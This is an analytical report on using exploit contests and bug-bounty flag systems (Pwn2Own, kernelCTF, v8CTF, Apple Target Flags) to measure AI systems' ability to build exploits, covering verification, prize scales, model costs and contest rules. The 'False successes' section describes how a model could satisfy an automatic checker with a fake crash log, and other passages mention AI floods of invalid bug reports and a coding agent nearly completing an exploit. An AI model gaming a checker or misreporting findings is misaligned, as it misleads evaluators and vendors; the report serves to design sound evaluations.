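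Making an exploit reliable also takes effort. A developer whose exploit works in 30% of attempts can enter it as it is, or keep working until it succeeds in 63% and raise the chance of winning from 66% to 95%. Testers should therefore record both when the exploit first worked and when it became reliable enough to enter. The first matters more to people worried about what the system can discover, and the second to people who have to defend against the finished exploit.

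## How a successful exploit is verified

To record when an AI system first produces a working exploit, testers need a reliable way to confirm that it works. Pwn2Own relies on people to do this. ZDI judges the demonstration, then ZDI and the vendor study the exploit and the white paper. Each step can expose a different kind of error, but neither establishes whether a person or an AI system made the exploit.

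### The demonstration

The Zero Day Initiative's (ZDI) Berlin rules require the exploit to make the target run instructions chosen by the contestant. The exploit must also retrieve sensitive information that ZDI selects and that a sandboxed program could not normally read.

These conditions mainly rule out a staged demonstration. On their own machine, contestants could switch off a defence or install a helper program beforehand, and a video might not show either change. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) rules for Cork also require every flaw to be present in the version that ZDI installed, so contestants cannot bring a more vulnerable component.

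Requiring contestants to retrieve sensitive information guards against a program that merely displays a convincing result. ZDI tells contestants before the contest what they will have to retrieve. This is harmless if they learn only where the information is, but a contestant who also knew its contents could write them into the exploit and display them without leaving the sandbox. An AI test should announce only the location and put a new random value there before each attempt.

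A demonstration does not show why the exploit worked. This is most obvious with coding agents, which run commands as part of their normal job, so a running command is not enough to prove an exploit. The Berlin rules required actions outside the agent's sandbox and permissions. They excluded the use of intended functions and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) that cross no security boundary. Someone has to decide whether the agent's makers intended a given behaviour, which the outcome on screen does not show. Similarly, entries in the privilege escalation category had to use a kernel flaw, but an exploit that gained administrator rights through a badly configured service could look the same on stage.

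### The exploit and the white paper

The next step is meant to answer these questions. A contestant who does not supply both the exploit and a white paper is disqualified, even after a successful demonstration. The white paper must:

- give the version of the target and any conditions that affect success;
- explain how to run the exploit and every technique it uses;
- classify each flaw by type, using a standard catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration;
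- show the code responsible for each flaw, with the contestant's own comments on what goes wrong.

Once ZDI has both the exploit and the explanation, it can run the exploit again and compare the two. This may show that the exploit depends on an intended feature, a flaw that the contestant has not described, or a flaw in the wrong product. The first flaw in a chain has to be in the registered target, and so does any sandbox escape that does not go through the kernel.

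When people did all the work, a good white paper was also fair evidence that its author understood the exploit, but AI makes that evidence weaker. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) describes a Linux exploit that one of the company's researchers prepared for another contest, TyphoonPwn. The researcher used AI to find the flaw, trigger it and make the exploit more reliable, and chose to work quickly "rather than fully understanding every aspect from the ground up". The article is still detailed and technical, so someone can take shortcuts during development and explain the exploit properly afterwards. But a model could also write the whole white paper, including the comments that are supposed to be the contestant's own.

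Testers can check an explanation of an exploit without knowing who wrote it. They can fix only the flaws it describes in a copy of the target, then run the exploit against that copy. If the exploit still works, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If it fails, the explanation is probably right, although the fix may have broken the exploit by accident, for instance by changing how the program arranges its memory. Fixing one flaw at a time would also show which flaws the chain needs. For products whose source code is not public, testers would need the vendor's help.

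### Confirmation by the vendor

ZDI and the vendor check whether the flaws match reports they already hold, which would make them collisions. They need the white paper for this, because two exploits that crash the same component may use different flaws. The check can't detect that someone else has already found a flaw and kept it secret. ZDI also has the final say on whether an entry succeeded, and because it can pay less for a collision, it may save money whenever it finds one. An AI test could avoid this conflict of interest by keeping the judges separate from the funder.

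The vendor's engineers then have to understand the flaw well enough to fix it. They know the code, can tell whether a behaviour was intended, and have no reason to overstate the contestant's finding, so their confirmation is the strongest evidence that a flaw is real. It is weaker evidence that the exploit works, because a vendor may fix a flaw without running the full chain.

Confirmation can also take the full 90 days that vendors have to issue a patch, though security products sometimes provide earlier evidence. By 19 May, three days after the Berlin contest ended, TrendAI had released nine network filters against flaws from the contest. Engineers need to know what the attack traffic looks like to write such a filter, so the contestants' material on those flaws was evidently usable. But the filters covered only four products, and TrendAI notes that network inspection does not work for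 some of the AI products.

ZDI may ask contestants to prove who they are, and company teams must name their employer, but these checks don't establish who or what wrote the exploit. Testers who want to prove that an AI wrote it need other evidence, such as records of the development work.

### Google's secret flags

Some programmes automate the first check. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the organiser places a secret text, the flag, where only a successful attacker should be able to read it. Google uses this method in kernelCTF, which covers the Linux kernel, and v8CTF, which covers V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Both run continuously and accept exploits for zero-days and n-days.

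*I Missed One TLB Shootdown* (Anand, 2026) gives a contestant's account of kernelCTF. Google runs the exploit as an ordinary user in a restricted process inside a virtual machine. The flag is outside that process and only the administrator account can read it, so the exploit has to take control of the virtual machine's kernel. A crash does not count, nor does administrator access on the contestant's own computer. Anand captured a flag with a flaw that already had a public patch and a public program to trigger it, so the flag proved that the exploit worked but not that the flaw was new.

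Google's kernelCTF rules pay $21,337 for the first exploit against each release of the long-term-support kernel. There are three bonuses:

- $10,000 if the exploit works in at least 90% of runs;
- $20,000 if it does not use unprivileged user namespaces, a feature that gives ordinary users access to more of the kernel's code;
- $20,000 if the flaw is a zero-day.

Google pays up to another $21,000 for an exploit against the kernel it uses on its own servers. Together these amounts come to $92,337.

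Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) reports a reward of exactly that size for an exploit that worked 97% of the time. The company's flaw-finding system, VEGA, had discovered the flaw it used. *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026) reports that a team at Seoul National University received the same amount for a different flaw. The company's earlier post, *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (Nebusec, 2026), describes a system that uses language models to look for flaws and generate exploits. One of its discoveries led to a $10,500 reward, which matches the lower rate for the server kernel. Google paid for what each exploit did, so the sums don't measure how much of the work an AI system had done.

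A contestant who has captured the flag still has several steps to complete before Google pays. For a flaw without a patch, the process is:

1. The contestant submits the flag and a hash of the exploit. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The contestant reports the flaw to the Linux kernel's security team within seven days.
3. Once a patch is out, the contestant gives Google the details of the flaw.
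4. After public disclosure of the flaw, the contestant publishes the exploit with a step-by-step explanation. Google recommends waiting 30 days so that users can update.
5. Google's reviewers accept the exploit into a public collection, and Google pays.

The hash lets Google confirm later that the exploit existed when the contestant captured the flag, without holding an exploit for an unpatched flaw. An AI test with a frozen target could collect hashes instead of sealed copies of the exploits.

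Google measures reliability with an automated script and allows a reasonable number of reruns, which makes the 90% threshold easier to reach. If each check consisted of ten runs, an exploit that works 80% of the time would pass 38% of checks by succeeding at least nine times, and it would pass at least one check out of three 76% of the time. Testers who want an accurate rate should fix the number of runs in advance.

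People still check that an exploit uses the flaw it claims to use. In January 2026, a reviewer for *kernelCTF* added a label to the public discussion of lambdasprocket's entry, recording that a manual check had confirmed this. Another comment points out an unexplained number in the code. The rules require contestants to document such numbers.

v8CTF required reliable exploits from the start. Google (2023) invited contestants to exploit the version of V8 on its server and submit the flag through a form. The reward at launch was $10,000, which SecurityWeek said came on top of any payment for the flaw itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Bug Bounty Program Expands to Chrome V8, Google Cloud* reported that exploits had to finish in under five minutes and succeed at least 80% of the time. An exploit that works in 30% of attempts would therefore fail v8CTF, although it would win about two Pwn2Own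 contests in three.

Neither v8CTF nor kernelCTF tests a full chain. A v8CTF exploit attacks only the JavaScript engine, while a kernelCTF exploit starts with code already running on the machine.

### Apple's Target Flags

Apple's operating systems include flags that researchers capture by demonstrating control rather than by reading a secret. According to Apple's documentation, the system chooses random numbers each time it starts and stores them where any program can read them. A researcher has to make the vulnerable process use one of these numbers in a specified way, for example by trying to read from the memory address it represents. The process then crashes, and the crash log shows how much control the researcher had. Ordinary programs and the kernel have separate numbers. A second type of flag sits in the database that records which apps may access private data, and researchers capture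 it by changing its value.

Apple announced the flags in October 2025, along with higher rewards that depend on the outcome "regardless of the specific route through the system". It offers up to $2 million for a network attack that reaches the kernel without any action by the user, and up to $1 million if the user has to do something. In categories that have flags, researchers must use them to get the maximum reward.

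The crash-log flags work best for memory corruption. A chain of logic flaws like Tsai's can end with the attacker's code running without ever gaining control of a memory address, so a test that relied only on these flags could miss a full chain that judges would accept.

An Apple engineer still confirms each report before payment and checks that the crash could plausibly be exploited in a real attack. Apple then pays without waiting for a fix, though it otherwise requires one before payment.

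| | Pwn2Own | kernelCTF | Target Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the exploit works | Code runs and retrieves chosen data in front of judges | Secret text from a live server | Crash log with a random number, or a changed database entry |
| Main cost | Judges and rooms, then expert review | A server, then expert review | Expert review |
| How a false success could occur | An intended feature looks like a flaw | The flag leaks, or the server has a configuration error | The log comes from a program with no flaw |
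| Check on the cause | ZDI and the vendor study the white paper | Reviewers compare the exploit with its explanation | An engineer examines the report |
| Payment | Within eight weeks of meeting all requirements | After publication, at least 30 days after disclosure of the flaw | After confirmation, before a fix |

Flags make the first check faster, with less effort and less left to a judge's discretion. Experts still have to establish the cause under all three systems.

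### False findings

AI makes verification more important because models can produce plausible reports much faster than people can check them. Contestants in Berlin could discard their coding agents' false findings before the contest, but programmes that accept written reports from the public have had to deal with such findings themselves.

In March 2026, for example, Google's reward programme for flaws in its open-source software began to require better evidence, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. Google asked only for higher-quality proof in the statement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), although the article presented this as a ban on AI-generated reports. Google was receiving reports of invented flaws as well as real ones that hardly mattered, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs.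 Now it has too many reports* (2026).

The new requirement did not solve the problem. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the programme until 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were not valid. The pause does not affect kernelCTF, whose rules did not mention AI as of April. A programme that requires a flag from the start has less need of such a rule, because an invented flaw cannot produce a flag.

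Google also changed its Chrome rewards after a surge in AI-driven reports. SecurityWeek reported that Google was phasing out bonuses for some partial exploits and planned special versions of Chrome in which researchers could demonstrate certain kinds of memory access. Like flags, these demonstrations would replace part of a written argument with a result that Google can reproduce.

Apple's rules are more explicit and reject flaws "discovered by AI without proper validation." If someone repeatedly submits invalid reports, Apple may stop processing their reports for 180 days. During that time, it will still look at a report that includes a captured flag or a complete virtual machine demonstrating the problem.

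### False successes

A model can also satisfy an automatic checker without a real exploit. To illustrate what a captured flag looks like, Apple's documentation includes a short sample program that looks up the random address and tries to read from it. The program crashes and produces a log with the right number in the right place, even though it has attacked only itself and exploited no flaw. A checker that only searched for the number would accept this log, but an engineer should reject it because Apple's rules require the crash to occur in the vulnerable process.

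The database flag has the same limitation. Apple suggests that researchers test it by giving Terminal full disk access and changing the value by hand. The checking command then reports that the database has been modified, as it would after a real attack, so its output doesn't show whether making the change required exploiting a flaw.

These are demonstrations by Apple, not attempts by an AI system to cheat. But a model rewarded for a matching log could easily arrive at the same shortcut without intending to deceive, because the shortcut is much easier to find than a real exploit.

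A reliable checker matters most when a developer runs a model many times and keeps whatever passes. Suppose 0.1% of runs produce a real exploit and 1% bypass the checker. In 10,000 runs, that would mean about 10 real exploits and 100 false ones, so about nine in ten recorded successes would be false. More runs would produce more of both without improving the ratio.

Testers can make the check harder to fool by keeping the flag on a separate machine, changing it for every run and confirming that the exploit attacked the right process. They should also have experts examine a random sample of the successes. If a tenth of the successes were false, a sample of 22 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. Once reviewers understand the shortcut behind a false success, they can search the other runs for it.

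### The judges' time

Expert review is the scarce resource in all of these programmes. In Berlin, ZDI ran attempts in several rooms at once, and TrendAI's reviewers could not attend every disclosure. ZDI also closed registration early because the contest was full.

Apple faces the same shortage on a larger scale. In August, Washenko (2026) reported in *Apple caps bug bounty program due to deluge of AI submissions* that the company had capped the number of reports each person may submit. People still have to check every report before Apple can confirm it, according to Chris (2026) in *Apple begrenzt Bugreports*. Such limits can also delay valid reports. Researchers at Bynario complained that the new policy had held up their reports of dozens of flaws, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026).

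An AI test could use flags to decide which exploits experts should review. If a model produces 1,000 candidate exploits and 20 capture a flag, reviewers need to examine only those 20. A developer would enter only a few full chains in a public contest, so the judges could examine every one, including any logic-flaw chain that the automatic check had missed.

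## Prize money as a scale of difficulty

Once judges have accepted an exploit, testers still have to decide how impressive it is. Pwn2Own suggests a simple way to do this, because ZDI puts a dollar value on every target. The main prizes for 2026, from the Zero Day Initiative rules for Berlin and the Zero Day Initiative rules for Cork, were:

| Target | What the exploit has to achieve | Prize |
|---|---|---|
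| Red Hat Linux | Privilege escalation | $20,000 |
| Windows 11 | Privilege escalation | $30,000 |
| macOS | Privilege escalation | $60,000 |
| Firefox | Renderer only | $50,000 |
| Firefox | Renderer, then sandbox or Windows kernel | $100,000 |
| Chrome or Edge | Renderer only | $75,000 |
| Chrome or Edge | Escape through the Windows kernel | $125,000 |
| Chrome or Edge | Escape through the browser itself | $175,000 |
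| VMware ESXi | Escape from a virtual machine | $150,000 |
| Microsoft Hyper-V | Escape from a virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Samsung Galaxy S26 | Remote attack | $50,000 |
| Google Pixel 10 or iPhone 17 | Remote attack | $300,000 |
| WhatsApp | One-click attack | $200,000 |
| WhatsApp | Zero-click attack | $300,000 |

Testers could use these prizes to rank targets by difficulty. They could also treat the prizes as a ratio scale, where twice the prize means twice the difficulty, and add up the money an AI system would have won. Fifteen Linux privilege escalations would then count as much as one remote takeover of an iPhone, since both come to $300,000.

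ZDI also awards points, and the contestant with the most becomes "Master of Pwn". For every target in both sets of rules, the points equal the prize divided by 10,000, so they add no independent information about difficulty. Hyper-V, for example, is worth 25 points and Linux two.

Pwn2Own's points correct for some of the luck in the cash payments. ZDI pays later winners on the same target less, but does not reduce their points. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) records a fourth-round win against Windows 11 that earned only $15,000 but still three points, as many as a first win in 2026. Childs reported that DEVCORE earned $505,000 and 50.5 points in Berlin this year, exactly $10,000 per point. Out Of Bounds, which had some collisions, earned about $7,500 per point. List prizes or points are therefore better for comparing contestants than cash, which depends partly on the random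 draw.

### Comparing the prizes with each other

Parts of the list are consistent. Adding a kernel exploit to a renderer exploit raises the prize by $50,000 for Chrome or Firefox on Windows, and by $100,000 for Safari on a Mac. As a separate entry, a Windows kernel exploit earns $30,000 and a Mac kernel exploit earns $60,000. In both settings, ZDI pays twice as much for the Mac kernel as for the Windows kernel, and it pays about two thirds more for either one when the attack has to start inside a browser. The extra money makes sense, since a renderer can reach much less of the kernel than an ordinary program can.

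Other comparisons are harder to explain by difficulty. The Galaxy S26 and the Pixel 10 both run Android and have the same rules for a remote attack, but the Pixel prize is six times as large. The WhatsApp prize is the same on both phones. A remote attack on the Galaxy also earns as much as one on a Sonos smart speaker. The Galaxy may well be easier to break into than the Pixel, but nothing in the rules suggests it is six times easier.

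The prize for a stage also depends on the target. For Chrome, ZDI pays more for a sandbox escape through the browser than for one through the kernel. For Safari it pays more for the kernel route, and for Firefox it pays the same for both. So testers can't apply the prize for a sandbox escape in one product to another.

### What else a prize reflects

A sponsor can raise a prize without changing the target. Childs wrote that Amazon Web Services co-sponsored the Berlin contest, which let ZDI pay more for flaws in Firecracker, Amazon's software for running small virtual machines. The Firecracker prize was $100,000, compared with $60,000 for each of the other two container products.

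Vendors also change their own rewards abruptly. In November 2026 OpenAI quadrupled its payments for flaws in its products, according to Schock (2026) in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*. A critical flaw in ChatGPT or its coding agent Codex now earns up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses raise the maximum to $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The increase does not mean that Codex became four times harder to attack. Pwn2Own's prize for Codex was $40,000 in both Berlin and Cork.

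Contest prizes also have to compete with what other buyers offer. Google's top kernelCTF reward is more than four times the Pwn2Own prize for Linux, although its conditions differ. Apple's top rewards for remote iPhone attacks are roughly three to seven times ZDI's $300,000 prize. A researcher with such an exploit would need a reason other than money to bring it to Pwn2Own in Cork, such as publicity, which can bring a security company customers.

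Brokers, who buy exploits for government customers, advertise much larger sums. In 2024 Crowdfense offered up to $7 million for iPhone exploits, $5 million for Android or WhatsApp exploits and $3 million for Chrome exploits. These offers are about 23 times ZDI's 2026 prize for the iPhone and about 17 times its prizes for the Pixel, WhatsApp and Chrome. The multiples could be similar because both lists measure difficulty, but equally because both buyers value exploits for widely used products. Brokers' customers also pay for secrecy, whereas ZDI passes every flaw to the vendor. The brokers' figures are maximum offers, and sellers may receive much less.

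### Prizes and results

If prizes tracked difficulty closely, contestants should have won the smaller ones and left the largest. In Berlin they did so only in part. These were the eight largest prizes there, before bonuses:

| Prize | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Microsoft Hyper-V | No entry |
| $200,000 | Microsoft Exchange, a mail server | Won |
| $200,000 | Windows remote desktop | No entry |
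| $175,000 | Chrome with an escape through the browser | No entry |
| $175,000 | Edge with an escape through the browser | Won |
| $175,000 | Safari with a macOS kernel exploit | Entries for the renderer only |
| $150,000 | VMware ESXi | Won once, one failure |
| $150,000 | Microsoft 365 applications | No entry |

Contestants won three of the eight prizes, and nobody tried for the other five. The Exchange exploit earned the full $200,000, one of the highest payouts reported in SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). The ESXi winners could earn another $50,000 for reaching a second virtual machine. But several much smaller prizes had no entries either: $60,000 each for the container products containerd and Docker Engine, and $50,000 each for Adobe Reader and KVM, the virtual-machine software built into Linux. Firecracker's larger prize also had no entries.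 Three teams entered for the $50,000 Firefox renderer prize, but none won.

Of the 49 entries in the daily results, 41 were for prizes of $60,000 or less. Those that contestants attempted usually worked, while only half of the eight entries for larger prizes did. This supports a rough distinction in difficulty between targets with small and large prizes, but eight entries are too few to rank the targets with large prizes.

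A prize may go unclaimed because the target is too hard, another buyer pays more, or few researchers work on that product. In Berlin, ZDI may also have turned away an entry for lack of room. It has not published a list of those entries, so the empty rows in the table do not prove that nobody had a working exploit.

A large prize can also produce more wins, because more people try and they spend longer preparing. In Cork, three teams broke into the Pixel 10, which was at the top of the price list, and earned an average of about $187,000 each. The team that failed against a Brother printer on the first day was competing for only $20,000. WhatsApp may have had no winner, since Kovacs mentions phones, printers and smart speakers among the products for which ZDI paid in Cork, but not messaging apps.

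### The cost of a Linux exploit

Linux is the only target where AI costs can be compared directly with a contest prize. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that an automated system had found 948 privilege-escalation flaws in the Linux kernel and written patches for them, at a model cost of $1.2 million. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) put the average at $1,279 per flaw with a working exploit, covering discovery, testing, exploitation and the proposed patch. Pwn2Own's prize for the same kind of result was $20,000, almost 16 times as much.

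The two amounts measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the price of using the model, and excludes the cost of training it and the salaries of the people who designed the system and reviewed its findings. It is also an average over a very large search, so finding a single exploit might cost more or less.

A contestant also has to make the exploit work on the version ZDI chose, write a white paper and travel to the contest. The prize may be reduced if the flaw turns out to be known. Childs reported that one Linux entry in Berlin earned $7,000 because its flaw was partly known. If an entry has an 80% chance of working on stage, and half of the working entries earn $7,000 instead of $20,000, the expected payment is 0.8 × (0.5 × $20,000 + 0.5 × $7,000) = $10,800. This is still more than eight times OpenAI's average cost.

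The rest of the gap exists because ZDI sets prizes high enough to attract entrants, not to match what exploits cost to make. Entrants will usually take part only if they expect the money and publicity to outweigh their costs, so a prize that someone wins is a rough upper limit on what the winner expected to spend, and the actual cost can be far lower.

ZDI can also pay far above cost because it buys so few exploits. At $20,000 each, OpenAI's 948 flaws would have cost $19 million, more than 14 times ZDI's total payout in Berlin. No buyer would pay the contest price for that many. If AI systems make Linux exploits plentiful, ZDI may cut the prize or drop the target, but it has no reason to do either while a few entrants compete for a limited number of places.

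Prizes also change more slowly than AI costs. ZDI announced the Berlin prizes in March. In July, according to Radar Digital, an earlier OpenAI model found and exploited 166 Linux flaws for $513,690, or about $3,095 each. By October the average cost per flaw had fallen by 59%, even though developers had spent another three months fixing the kernel.

### When costs fall unevenly

If AI reduced the cost of every exploit by the same percentage, the ratios between their costs would stay the same. But suppose one exploit takes $10,000 of expert work and another takes $100,000. If AI cuts the first cost by 90% and the second by half, they fall to $1,000 and $50,000, and the ratio rises from 10 to 50. If it instead cuts the first by 40% and the second by 95%, the second exploit becomes cheaper, at $5,000 against $6,000. A price list based on human work would then rank the two in the wrong order.

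Costs appear to be falling at very different rates. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test in which generally available models looked for one critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. No model found it in May. Finding it cost $43 of model use in July and $4.24 in September, a fall of 90%. However, Xint sells AI security testing, and the result covers only finding a single flaw, not exploiting it.

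A new model can also change which tasks are feasible. Anthropic showed its models flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked them to write exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The exploits ran in the engine without the rest of the browser, so the results do not measure whether the models improved similarly at sandbox escapes.

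All of this evidence comes from open-source software. Exchange, ESXi and Hyper-V, which had some of the largest prizes in Berlin, are closed products, so a model has to work without most of their source code. If that makes AI less effective, costs for the targets with the largest prizes may fall later than those for Linux. Chrome could be an exception, because it has a high prize but most of its code is public. Testers would need to measure AI costs for each target before assuming that higher prizes mean higher costs.

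### Scoring AI agents in dollars

Researchers have already used bounties to score AI systems. In *BountyBench* (2025), Zhang, Ji and colleagues collected 40 flaws from 25 real software systems. Companies had paid between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. In separate tasks, AI systems had to find a flaw without a hint, exploit one from a description, and patch one. A dollar score is attractive because it gives more credit for flaws that someone considered important than for trivial ones.

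The first results also showed a weakness in dollar scoring. Three of the agents each found two of the 40 flaws (5%), but their scores were $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400. The ranking among them depended entirely on which two flaws each happened to find.

A later test by the SEC-bench project uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, many of which had earned their finders much larger bounties. An agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* lists the bounty and the result for each of 103 flaws. Grouped by bounty, the results are:

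| Bounty | Flaws | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000 or more | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| $20,000 to $25,000 | 24 | 3 | 13% |
| $7,000 to $15,000 | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| $2,000 to $6,000 | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| None | 17 | 10 | 59% |

Among the flaws that had earned a bounty, the agent did best on those with the highest bounties. It spent a total of $44 on model use to produce inputs for the six flaws it solved that had $55,000 bounties, while its most expensive run cost $51 and failed on a flaw with an $8,000 bounty. The bounties evidently did not predict which flaws this agent would find difficult. This is understandable, because Google paid for the discovery of dangerous flaws, and the agent had to trigger flaws that someone had already found. Its training data may also have included some of them.

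The six $55,000 flaws account for $330,000 of the agent's $486,000. A weaker agent in SEC-bench, *OpenCode (v1.14.19) + Kimi K2.6 (high)*, solved none of them and earned $53,000. The first agent therefore earned about nine times as much, but it had only about three times as many verified inputs (39 against 12). Without the $55,000 flaws, the dollar ratio would also be about three. Six flaws of the same type and price are too few to support a claim that one agent is nine times as capable as another.

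### Expert time and expert rankings

The main alternative to prize money is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by this measure and estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Hours support ratios better than prizes do, because a 40-hour task takes twice as long as a 20-hour one. They also don't change when a sponsor contributes money.

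Contest records contain no such times, and collecting them would be difficult. Google Project Zero's quick work on the Pixel 10 driver is a poor guide, because the researchers already had a working first stage and knew the previous phone. A newcomer might have needed weeks. The time needed to find a zero-day also depends heavily on luck. If three experts need 40, 80 and 400 hours, the average is 173 hours but the median is 80. If a fourth gives up after 500 hours, testers know only that this person would have needed longer. Leaving out the failures would make the hardest targets look easier than they are.

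Experts now also use AI, as the STAR Labs researcher did for TyphoonPwn, so the hours spent on that Linux exploit would understate the work an unaided person would need. Testers could ask experts to work without AI, but the result would be less and less representative of how experts work.

Asking experts to compare targets would be cheaper. Each judge would see two targets at a time and say which is harder. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method, would then give each target a score. If targets A and B have scores a and b, the chance of a judge rating A harder is a/(a + b). Berlin's 31 targets form 465 pairs, so ten judges could cover them all with fewer than 50 comparisons each. The ranking would include targets that nobody attempted, such as Hyper-V. Judges should not see the prizes, which might influence them.

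These scores do not measure effort either, only how far judges agree. If 80% of judges consider A harder than B, A's score is four times B's, but even if every judge considered A harder, it might take only slightly longer. Testers could time experts on a few targets and use the judges' comparisons to place the other targets between them. The estimates would still describe difficulty for humans, so testers would have to check separately whether AI systems find the same targets hard.

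### How far the prizes can be trusted

Prizes can be used to rank exploits by difficulty to a limited extent, but not to calculate how many times harder one is than another. The ranking is most credible within one product, where a larger prize requires control of more of the system. For a person, a Chrome exploit that escapes the sandbox is normally harder than one that stops in the renderer. There are exceptions, such as Tsai's Edge chain, which reached the $175,000 result without taking over the renderer, which is the $75,000 result. Across products, a very large difference in prize is some evidence of a difference in difficulty, but the Galaxy and Pixel prizes show how easily other considerations can produce such a gap.

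Testers should therefore report which targets an AI system broke, what each exploit achieved, and what each cost to develop. A total in dollars would not distinguish a system that can repeat one low-prize result many times from one that can complete a full chain. Testers can still use the prizes to choose a range of targets before the test, provided they judge each target's difficulty by the AI results.

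## Whether AI-made entries are allowed, and how contestants use AI

An AI system cannot register for Pwn2Own, but a person can bring an exploit that an AI system made. This follows from what the Berlin and Cork rules require of a contestant and what they leave out, though the rules do not state it directly.

### Who can be a contestant

Under Zero Day Initiative's rules for Berlin, an individual, a team or a company could register. Contestants had to:

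- be adults under the law of the place where they live;
- come to the contest in person;
- have a researcher account with ZDI;
- live outside countries under US embargo or sanctions;
- register only once, with no more than one registration per company.

ZDI can demand proof of identity at any time. Contestants also agree to cover any third-party claims against ZDI, which only a person or company can do. A model has no legal identity and cannot meet these conditions, so someone has to enter on its behalf.

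The Berlin rules excluded employees of Trend Micro and of Amazon Web Services, the co-sponsor, and members of their households. An AI company that sponsored a future contest would probably have to bar its own staff from entering. Public-sector employees may compete only outside their official role, which seems to rule out an entry by a government institute that tests AI systems.

Zero Day Initiative's rules for Cork repeat these conditions, except that Amazon is no longer on the list of excluded employers.

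### What the rules leave out

Neither set of rules bans AI tools, limits their use or requires contestants to disclose it. The rules mention language models only as part of the products under attack. For example, under the Cork rules, prompts used against a coding agent should be "model-agnostic", meaning that the attack should not depend on which model runs the agent. Zero Day Initiative published ten blog posts between 16 September and 18 November 2026, and none of their titles announces a policy on AI-made entries.

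The rules mention authorship only in requiring the white paper to include "contestant-authored" comments on the code that contains each flaw. They do not require this of the exploit or the rest of the white paper, and they do not define the term. A researcher who writes a comment in Korean and has a model translate it is presumably still its author, while one who pastes in a model's explanation unread probably is not. ZDI would have trouble telling the two apart, and it does not seem to enforce the requirement strictly. Trend Micro's review of the Berlin contest reports that nearly all the contestants its author asked had used a language model for the white paper, and does not suggest that any of them broke the rules.

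Contestants can't fully rely on this omission, because ZDI alone decides what counts as a successful entry and can change the rules without notice. For anyone planning to enter an exploit made entirely by an AI system, it would be safer to ask ZDI first.

ZDI could also require contestants to disclose AI use by adding one question to the registration form. Contestants must already answer ZDI's questions truthfully and completely, and ZDI may disqualify those who do not. The form may already include such a question, since the published rules mention the form but do not reproduce it.

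### How contestants used AI in Berlin

Two accounts from inside the organising company describe how contestants worked. TrendAI spoke with teams over the three days and found that most had used AI agents to work out where a product could be attacked, find flaws and build exploits. Only a few teams had used no AI. The Trend Micro review was written by someone who took part in the disclosures for some of the AI products, and every team there had used a language model at some point.

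The accounts may differ between "most" and "every" because they counted different things. A team that used a model only to translate its white paper is an AI user by the review's standard, even though it did not use an agent to develop an attack. The review also covers only teams attacking AI products, and probably mainly those whose exploits worked, because disclosure follows a successful demonstration. Neither account gives the number of teams questioned.

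The review also separates the uses by task:

- Nearly everyone used a model for the white paper, and teams that do not work in English found it especially helpful for translation.
- Many used a coding agent for the first search for flaws.
- Some used AI mainly to develop the exploit, in particular to disguise it from security software.

None of the teams in either account is reported to have left a whole chain to an AI system.

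Everyone who searched for flaws with an agent reported many false positives. The reviewer was not troubled by this, because ordinary flaw-hunting also leads to many dead ends and an agent reaches them much faster. The time lost to false reports depends on who checks them. If an agent produces 100 reports overnight and five are real, a team that needs half an hour per report spends ten hours for each real flaw, while a team that needs five minutes spends less than two. The same agent is therefore much more useful to an expert, who can check reports quickly, and a win with its help partly reflects the expert's judgement.

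During these disclosures, nobody reported using Anthropic's Mythos or belonging to an AI company's security programme. Anthropic was still restricting access to Mythos, so these teams presumably used models that anyone could buy, with the usual safeguards. The reviewer tried coding agents under similar conditions and could get very close to a working exploit before the agent flagged the conversation as a possible policy violation. The results of the teams questioned in Berlin are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models of May 2026 could have contributed. Someone else in Berlin may have used Mythos, or a team with access may have preferred not to mention it.

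Anthropic later released Mythos to the public as Fable 5, but with restrictions that, in the reviewer's opinion, make it not very useful to security researchers. Contestants in Cork therefore had access to newer models than contestants in Berlin did, but those models did not necessarily give them more help with exploits.

The reviewer also suspects that the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and directs its work, may matter more than the model. This is one person's impression from using such systems. If so, two teams with the same model could get very different results, and neither result would be a good measure of the model alone. The reviewer predicts that next year's contestants will build their own harnesses and perhaps run models on their own computers to keep their findings from leaking. If they run models locally, the model's developer would have no record of the work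 either.

### Xint's second place in Cork

Xint's results at Cork look more like an AI win. Xint, a business of the security company Theori, sells AI systems that search for flaws and check whether they can be exploited. It finished second overall and, according to Gibson, earned $150,000 for a remote exploit of the Pixel 10 that involved one collision.

That payout was half the listed prize, but a collision or an earlier win against the same phone would explain the reduction, so the lower amount doesn't show whether AI was used.

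Gibson's report does not mention AI in connection with Xint's entry. On the first day's schedule, Childs listed two of the company's other entries under people's names: Taisic Yun against LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to language models, and Joohyun Park against a Philips lighting controller. These names are not evidence against a large role for AI, because the rules would require a person to be present even if a model had done all the work.

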